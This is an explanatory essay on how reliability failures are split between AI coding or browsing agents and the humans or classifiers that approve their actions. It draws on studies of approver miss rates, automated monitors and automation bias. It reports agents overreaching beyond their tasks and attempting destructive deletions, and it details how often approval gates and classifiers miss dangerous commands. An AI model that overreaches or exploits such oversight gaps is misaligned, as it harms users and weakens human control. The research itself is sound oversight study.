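# Assigning blame between an AI agent and its human approver when measuring reliability

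## The approval step and what is counted

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, editing files, running commands or buying things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as AI models that developers have given tools (a memory, a web browser, a computer interface), with code called scaffolding joining the tools to the model. Because a wrong action can delete data or spend money, many organisations have the agent propose an action, which a person, the approver, accepts or blocks before it runs. The approval gate is the point in the workflow where the proposal waits for the approver. Human checking of some kind is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before intervention and 74% relied mainly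 on human evaluation.

When an approver accepts a proposal that does harm, anyone who keeps reliability scores has to decide whether the failure counts against the agent, the approver, both, or the two as a pair. Each choice gives a different score from the same facts. This problem arose in the dispute over whether Amazon's coding agent Kiro or the people in charge of it caused a service outage. It is probably not rare. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

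### From proposal to outcome

An approved action passes through five stages: the agent proposes it, the approver sees some information about it, the approver decides, the action runs, and an outcome follows.

Only some of the actions an agent might take become proposals for a person to approve. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk ones proceed, and a person reviews the rest. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which presents a platform for scientific computing, gives a typical example. At its middle level of autonomy, the agent reads logs and edits files in the user's own project directories without asking, but needs approval to make changes elsewhere or submit any workflow. Such rules can change the error rate of either the agent or the approver even when both behave as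 before. Strict deny rules remove the most obvious bad proposals, which leaves the approver with harder ones. Generous allow rules remove easy good proposals, which raises the share of bad ones among the rest.

An approver may be shown a whole plan, a line-by-line view of a change to a file, or a request for wider permissions, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change, and how to undo it. Real prompts can contain much less information. The AI company Anthropic reproduces one in the documentation of its coding agent Claude Code. It has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program for running typed commands), the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and a question asking whether to proceed. The prompt doesn't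 show what the command will change or how to undo it. That is fine for running tests, but with an unfamiliar command the approver has to work out the consequences alone.

The simplest decision is yes or no, but many gates offer other options. Some let the approver edit the proposal before approving it, in which case the agent and the approver have both written the action that runs. Claude Code also offers "yes, and don't ask again", and for some types of command it saves that answer as a rule for future sessions in the same project. One decision then covers many later actions, which nobody reviews individually.

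A tool that needs approval runs only after the approver has answered. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, describes four steps. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, then returns the pending items with a saved state. The developer's application approves or rejects the items, and the same run resumes from the saved state. If the approver of a Claude Code action rejects it and adds a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason for the denial and continues working, and may well propose a revised action. A record should count that revision as a new proposal with its own decision.

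*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of approval gate from review after the fact. Someone who reviews finished work may be able to reverse an error but had no chance to stop it. The question of sharing blame for an approved failure arises because the approver did have that chance.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals at a gate. Forty are bad, meaning they would do harm if they ran, and the other 960 are good. The approver blocks 10 of the bad ones and 20 of the good ones. So 970 actions run, and 30 of them do harm.

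| | Approver approves | Approver blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposal (960) | 940: the action runs and does no harm | 20: false blocks |
| Bad proposal (40) | 30: misses; the action runs and does harm | 10: harm prevented |
| Total | 970 | 30 |
| Does anyone observe the outcome? | Yes, if the harm comes to light | No, because nothing ran |

A miss is the approval of a bad proposal, and the miss rate is the share of bad proposals approved, here 30 of 40, or 75%. A false block is the rejection of a proposal that would have been fine, and the false-block rate is 20 of 960, or about 2.1%. The harm rate is the share of executed actions that do harm, here 30 of 970, or about 3.1%. Without the approval step, all 1,000 actions would have run and 40 would have done harm, a rate of 4%. The approver therefore prevented 10 harmful actions but also blocked 20 useful ones.

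The numbers in the example are invented, but the overall approval rate of 97% is realistic. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be right, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because a perfect approver in the example would approve 960 of 1,000 proposals, or 96%. When bad proposals are rare, careless and perfect approvers can have almost the same approval rate, so telling them apart requires looking at which proposals they block.

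When the approver blocks a proposal, nothing happens, so the log cannot show whether the proposal was bad. In the example, the log would contain 970 approvals, 30 blocks and, at best, 30 reports of harm. It would fit an agent that errs 3% of the time as well as one that errs 6% of the time. If all 30 blocked proposals were good, the agent made only 30 bad proposals and the approver missed every one. If all 30 were bad, the agent made 60 bad proposals and the miss rate was 50%. The outcomes of approved actions are also only partly visible, since a defect that no one has noticed yet looks like a success.

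The approver can be a model instead of a person. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for new sessions on several of its plans. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, now reviews actions in place of the user. The session returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

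### Cause, reproach, payment and score

If one of the 30 harmful actions wiped a company's customer records, the question of who is to blame can mean at least four things.

The question of blame can be about causal responsibility, which is how much a party's conduct contributed to an outcome, apart from whether the party deserves criticism or owes money. Here the loss required both the agent's proposal and the human's approval, and perhaps also the absence of a backup, for which neither was responsible.

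Assigning blame can mean asking who should have acted differently, given what they knew and could do. An approver who had a one-line description and two hundred prompts to get through may have helped cause a loss and still deserve little criticism. It is doubtful whether reproaching software makes sense at all.

People do not separate blame from causal contribution well. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked participants to rate cause, blame and foreseeability separately for a human and an AI in the same chain of events. When one party told the other to hack bank accounts and the other obeyed, participants rated the human higher on all three, whether the human had given the order or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money and the other party chose hacking, participants gave higher ratings to whichever party did the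 hacking. The three ratings moved together in both versions, which is a reason for caution about using people's sense of blame to measure causal contribution. The scenario involves a deliberate crime, however, so the pattern may not carry over to honest mistakes.

Who pays for an error is a separate question from how reliable the system is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of an Air Canada customer who bought a full-fare ticket after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. The tribunal did not estimate how often the chatbot was wrong, and did not need to, because it was deciding only who bore the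 cost of one wrong answer.

The remaining question, and the main subject here, is whose reliability score should fall. Because a score summarises past errors to help someone decide how far to rely on a party next time, this answer can differ from the other three. An agent that worked from an outdated manual may deserve no reproach, but its users would want to know that it will probably make the same mistake again. A company may owe full damages for a failure so unusual that it should hardly change anyone's score.

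### What reliability scores measure

Organisations use such scores to choose between agents and to decide how much freedom to give the chosen one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum scores before an agent moves from a closed trial into production, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to consider making a type of action automatic if users always approve it. This second approach uses approvals as evidence about the agent, but they are weak evidence if the approver misses three bad proposals in four. Scores can also be used to set a standard for reviewers or give them feedback. Developers can also train agents to improve their scores, and the agents then learn to avoid whatever is counted as an error.

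Rabanser and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for measuring the agent's own reliability. They draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. For outcomes, each task is run several times and scored as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails in all five, while one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. By design, the score does not measure how well the agent performs. Other metrics compare the sequence of actions and the resources used from run to run.

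Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change. It is measured as the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances include failing tools, data in a new format, and reworded requests.

Predictability is whether users can tell from the agent's stated confidence when it will fail. The summary metric is one minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A failure at 90% confidence lowers the score more than twice as much as a failure at 60% confidence.

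Safety is measured narrowly here, by how often the agent breaks set constraints and how bad the consequences are. The score is 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation), with severity running from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. The overall reliability score averages only the other three dimensions, because including safety in the average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the team found only small gains in overall reliability, even as accuracy rose. They used two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service, so the finding covers a fairly narrow range of work. All twelve metrics describe the agent alone. The paper describes the approver as a "reliability backstop" whose presence makes an imperfect agent tolerable. How tolerable the agent becomes depends on the approver's miss rate, and in the worked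 example the approver lowers the harm rate only from 4% to 3.1%.

When the safety formula is applied to real operations, the score depends on the approver as well as the agent. If every bad proposal in the example counts as a high-severity violation, the agent scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 when tested alone, with nobody to block anything. The score is about 0.969 when computed from the 970 actions that ran. A sharper approver might block 30 of the 40 bad proposals and the same 20 good ones. Then 10 of the 950 actions that run would do harm, and the score would rise to about 0.989 even though the agent made the same proposals.

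The share of proposals that end in harm equals the share that are bad multiplied by the approver's miss rate: 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03. Halving either factor halves the harm, and the formula gives no basis for deciding which factor should have been smaller. The miss rate also depends on both the approver and the kind of bad proposal the agent makes. If an agent's rare errors look plausible, the same approver will miss a larger share of them than if they were glaring.

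Some researchers conclude that reliability should be measured for the person and the AI together. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that testing an agent in isolation misstates its safety wherever a person works alongside it. If a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI checker misses 30%, both miss the same hazard 6% of the time, provided their errors are independent. However, Radpour's AI is a second checker, and the gains shrink when people defer to it. At an approval gate, the agent is the source of the hazard, and in this example the approver is the only check on it.

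*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formal test for deployment. In its main case, the agent finishes its work, the system accepts results above a confidence threshold, and a person reviews the rest. Overall reliability is *R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*ₕ, where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the success rate among those cases, and *a*ₕ is the success rate among reviewed cases. The paper applies the test to audits of patient records, with 16 agent systems and 750 cases. Two of the systems had nearly equal accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a joint target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%.

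The human term is the less certain part of this result because the case study assumed a level of reviewer performance. The method does report the lowest *a*ₕ at which a system would still pass, and an organisation can hold its reviewers to that standard. But when every proposal needs a person's approval, *c* is zero and the score depends entirely on *a*ₕ, which already mixes the agent's errors with the approver's. A company can use a score for the pair to decide whether to run the arrangement at all. To decide whether to replace the agent or retrain the approver, it also needs a charging rule, which determines whose record an approved action counts against when it fails. The candidate rules assign all 30 failures in the example differently.

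## How often human approvers stop a bad proposal

The worked example assumed that the approver misses 75% of bad proposals. People missed even more in the largest direct measurement, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Each tester worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study and answered its permission prompts. Partway through the session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

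Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. They blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, would produce such a fall. But Anthropic doesn't report assigning the number of earlier prompts at random, and people who click through quickly get through more prompts, so part of the fall may be due to more of these people reaching 50 prompts.

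With so many testers, chance could shift the result by only about two percentage points either way. The study's setting raises larger doubts. Anthropic was testing its own product and reported the result in the article announcing it as the new default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and a developer connected to a live customer database might read more carefully. Other features of the study may have helped the testers do better than approvers normally would. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's unintentional mistake often looks reasonable.

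Anthropic also ran its automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published counts are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have stopped only six more commands. Because Anthropic planted every dangerous command, these counts can also be used to test capture-recapture, a method for estimating how many errors no checker caught.

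The automated check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out. It did somewhat worse on real errors. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The check missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so the test cannot show whether people would miss more or fewer. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its tester study supports the narrower claim that the check does better than a typical approver.

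Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. The rate for sessions with the automated check was 2.4%, and it was lower than the rate for manual approval at every level of severity.

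This comparison draws on real work and real damage, but the automated check was optional at the time, so the people who turned it on may have given the agent different tasks. The percentages also describe the agent and its checker together, so manual sessions could contain more harm either because approvers missed more bad proposals or because the agent made more of them.

### When approvers are looking for errors

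People do much better at spotting dangerous commands when they know that some are coming. The evidence comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026), written by the game's author, reports on 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the game warned players to expect them. Players missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete every file on the machine.

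Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that were also clearly dangerous. This figure and the game's come from different people and different commands, and many of the game's threats represent a hijacked agent rather than an honest mistake. Still, the gap is so wide that most of the testers probably weren't really reading the commands, and an inability to recognise danger is unlikely to be the main reason for their misses.

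In trying to catch threats, players also blocked safe commands. They rejected one routine command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

Misses are harder to blame on inattention when the agent's mistake is doing too much. In the simulated day mentioned earlier (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*), the agent attempted 18 actions across email, travel and shopping. The assigned tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. No attacker was involved. Thirty-four participants, none of whom worked in software, approved or denied every action. They approved 94.1% of the required actions and 96 of the 238 overreaching ones, a miss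 rate of 40.3%.

For another 44 participants, a model let eight of the required actions through and referred the other ten actions to them, seven of which were overreach. These participants had fewer prompts to answer and a much higher share of bad ones, yet they approved 46.1% of the overreach. The whole session took about eleven minutes, so fatigue can hardly explain this rate.

Participants may have been happy with some of the extra actions. Of the 34 who decided on everything, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call lowers the miss rate from 40.3% to 32.4%. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, which suits the study because the classification is the same for every participant. But anyone who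 keeps an approver record has to decide whether approving an unrequested but welcome action counts as a miss. The simulation also had no real consequences, and people may guard their own bank records more closely than a fictional user's.

### Commands, plans and consequences

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this contrast as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. It does count against the idea that users accept whatever appears on the screen. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and usually comes before the user has waited for any work, whereas the command in a permission prompt is a single step in technical notation that interrupts a job already under way.

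However, users may reject a safe plan because it is too ambitious or because they prefer another library, so the 39% doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch. Approving a plan also can't replace approving its steps, because a sound plan can lead to a harmful command. One incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log began with a request to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. A plan that repeated this request would have looked fine, but the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local copies.

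Commands have the opposite weakness, because they state the exact step but often hide its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and user review was a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script. In the browser game, players approved a similar command, `npm run analyze`, 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that the script it ran sent data to an outside server.

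How much would it help to show the consequences? Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions. Half the proposals were bad. In a typical case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent asked to send a file that it had built from the raw invoices. The file name and the recipient both looked fine. Twenty participants used each of four interfaces:

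| What the approver saw | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

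Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this further gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a gain of 19.7 points to a loss of 3.8. In the scenarios, planted instructions had misled the agent, though an agent that had misunderstood its task could make the same request.

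The better interface also had drawbacks, which matter more when bad proposals are rare. For the 40 bad and 960 good proposals in the worked example, the rates in the top row give 22 misses and 80 false blocks, while those in the bottom row give about 10 misses and 136 false blocks. With the better interface, approvers would prevent 12 more harmful actions, but they would also block 56 more good ones and spend nearly five more hours reading. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits to a draft. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with 4% bad proposals as with 50%, which is doubtful given how Anthropic's testers did with a single bad proposal.

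The miss rate therefore depends partly on the gate. The volunteers in the top and bottom rows came from the same pool and judged the same proposals, but one group missed more than twice as many bad ones as the other.

Asking people to approve larger decisions doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. In the randomised trial behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. They chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, and because the researchers had picked that option at random, its merits cannot explain such high agreement. This suggests that approvers would often accept a bad recommendation on a matter of judgement, although following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake here, since such questions often have more than one reasonable answer.

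### Checking without finding the error

Even approvers who examine the agent's work miss a lot. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) distinguishes three meanings of "oversight". Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did, such as reading the code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

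The researchers had 36 participants each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants handed over the code when they were satisfied with it, a decision similar to an approval, although they could also repair the code themselves.

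Participants resolved the defect in 28 of 71 usable cases (39%). In 65 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but in only 40 did they examine a risk that arose from the task's requirements. In 35 they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in 30 they understood what the evidence meant. They fixed 26 of those 30 defects, and made the other two repairs after direct inspection or more general checking. An approver needs only to recognise a defect, not repair it, and participants recognised 32 of the 71, a miss rate of 55%.

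In one of the tasks, a billing program, an approver could test the agent's code carefully and still miss the bug. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had resolved the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 solutions in which the defect remained. After the first round of three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of defects resolved rose from 28% in that round to 51% in the second, but average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. The share resolved also varied by task, from 8% on the hardest to 75% on the easiest. Time spent was a better guide, averaging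 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. But it would still be a poor substitute for a record of errors caught, because difficult code takes longer to read whether or not the reader finds anything.

Experience seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but one group had only six people and the other seven. A visible failure may also have made participants more alert for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases involve only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

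Similar problems appear outside programming. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the right figure.

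For their last study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and stated its assumptions. Participants judged finished answers, half of them wrong, using either this interface or the ordinary record of the agent's steps. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the old. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct ones. With the new interface, they identified errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. These figures are rough because there were only 12 participants. People would probably check less in ordinary work than they did in an hour with a researcher, when they had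 the time and motivation to check.

### What an approval rate can show

A 97% approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, which means approving without an examination that could have changed the decision. Even the perfect approver in the worked example would accept 96% of proposals. An automated reviewer at OpenAI approves an even larger share, which boredom is unlikely to explain. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a separate agent reviews those requests and approves about 99% of them. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer and it denied seven.

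But a high approval rate doesn't show that human approvers are attentive either, because it has too little to do with the miss rate. Let *q* be the share of proposals that are bad, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate. The share of proposals blocked is then

*b* = *q*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *q*)*f*.

An approval rate of 97% means that *b* is 3%, but it doesn't determine the other three quantities. Since false blocks cannot be negative, the miss rate must be at least 1 − *b*/*q*. If 10% of an agent's proposals are bad, approvers who block only 3% of proposals are missing at least 70% of the bad ones. If 4% are bad, they are missing at least a quarter. If 3% or fewer are bad, the miss rate could be anything from zero to 100%, so the approval rate shows that approvers are missing bad proposals only if we already know that more than 3% are bad.

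A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic put Claude Code's approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and by August it was 97%. The rise could have come from better proposals, less careful users, or a change in which commands reach the approval prompt, since a growing number of users have set rules that automatically approve whole classes of command.

Suppose that 1% of proposals are bad and that two approvers each block 2.5% of good ones. The careful approver misses 10% of bad proposals, and the careless one misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did. Over 1,000 proposals, the careful approver accepts about 966 and the careless one about 974. A slight difference in how often they block good proposals would hide or reverse that gap. If each instead reviewed 50 proposals already known to be bad, the careful approver would accept about five and the careless one about 43.

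A seeded error is a known bad proposal that a tester inserts to test the approver and does not allow to run. Anthropic's swapped prompt was an example. Seeded errors separate the approver's performance from the agent's because the tester, rather than the agent, decides what the approver sees. The test must also include good proposals, since an approver who blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

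The result still depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. Yan's participants approved between 21% and 88% of the overreach, depending on the action, and players of the browser game missed disguised destructive commands far more often than obvious ones. An approver's score on glaring errors may be a poor predictor of how they handle the plausible mistakes a particular agent makes.

Measuring individual approvers also takes many seeded errors per person. Anthropic gave each tester one, so the 13.6% describes only the group. It could mean that about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case an organisation could pick out the careful approvers, and in the second it would have to change the approval step. Even with 20 seeded errors per person, a miss rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22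 percentage points either way. Planting many more in a short period would narrow the margin, but approvers would come to expect them and would probably miss fewer than they do in ordinary work.

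## Why approvers miss errors and whether accountability helps

Whether a miss should count against the approver depends partly on its cause. Sometimes the approver has evidence of the danger but doesn't look at it, and sometimes the prompt contains no such evidence. Most experiments on the causes come from aviation, baggage screening and medicine, where people have worked alongside automation for decades.

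### Following the suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it. Approving a bad proposal is normally an error of commission, but it also involves omission when the agent's description leaves out a side effect.

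In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

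Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unreported events (3%), while students with it missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted every one.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events compared with 83.7 for the others. But the aid alone was correct on 88. The reported averages imply that the students corrected about 5.6 of its 12 errors and made about five mistakes where it had been right. They therefore scored almost exactly what they would have scored by always following the aid. Someone who recorded only the pair's score would see a respectable result and could not tell that the human check had added almost nothing.

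Experts also follow wrong suggestions, though less often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced group graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

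One explanation for missed errors is that people move their attention away from whatever seems to be working. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which volunteers handled two flight tasks by hand while automation monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The problem largely disappeared when watching the engines was their only job. Approvers of an agent's commands are often in a similar position to the volunteers who missed more failures, because the agent is usually right and they have other work to do while it runs.

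### Rare errors

People also miss things because those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in a 2005 visual search task, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It matters for breast screening, where only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

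Because of this effect, an approver's record can look worse when the agent improves. Suppose Wolfe's figures held at an approval gate and an agent improved until only 1% of its proposals were bad instead of half. The approver's miss rate would more than quadruple, even though the number of harmful actions per 1,000 proposals would fall from 35 to three. Searching an image differs from reading a command, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

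Boredom may explain much of why approvers miss errors. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of screens for some participants and on 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, the program asked participants whether their minds had wandered. Participants missed a larger share of the Ts when they were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. This result relies on people reporting their lapses honestly, but it suggests that long runs of harmless items cause some of the inattention that an organisation might blame on the approver.

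Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven simple remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare targets, and the bursts also increased false alarms.

A newer version of that remedy resembles the use of seeded errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched 250 screens, 10% of which contained a target. Adding 50 screens with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets without noticeably increasing false alarms. This worked both when the added screens were scattered through the task and all contained a target, and when they were in one block and half did. In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit depended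 on how often the added screens contained the matching one.

Seeded errors may therefore help an approver catch errors as well as measure how many they catch, but mainly for the kinds of error that the tester plants. An approver who practices on planted file deletions may be no better at noticing an email to the wrong customer. Seeding errors also may not work better than adding a second reviewer. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not raise the detection rate above that of having two people examine each image.

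### Effort, knowledge and lost skill

Many gates make approval easier than rejection, which can require an explanation or a corrected version. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of that extra work on 2,784 people. Participants checked emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI output but had chosen them by hand, including the errors. Randomly chosen participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

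The people who had to supply a correction accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy did not differ in a fuller statistical model. The extra work made people more willing to accept figures without making them less accurate overall. That would still be a problem at a gate where approving an error does far more harm than blocking something correct. Requiring a written reason for each rejection but none for an approval would probably push people the same way.

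The knowledge needed to spot an error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to understand the reporting rules to spot the error, they caught only 31%, even though the rules were on the screen. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones.

Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences nobody could realistically assess in the time available. A fuller explanation from the agent may not help. Lumbroso cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, correct or not. An approver needs something to check, such as the contents of the script a command will run.

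Approvers may also lose the ability to check an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the longer people rely on agents, the less practice they get at the work they are supposed to judge. They also lose context, so a developer who didn't write a program may not know what a proposed change will break. This argument updates the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: operators who rarely do a job by hand are poorly prepared to take over when the machine fails.

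Mitchell and colleagues only review other people's research, but medicine offers some direct evidence of lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight suspicious growths. When working without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If the loss of skill is real, an approver could become less capable simply by doing the job as designed.

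### Making people answer for their decisions

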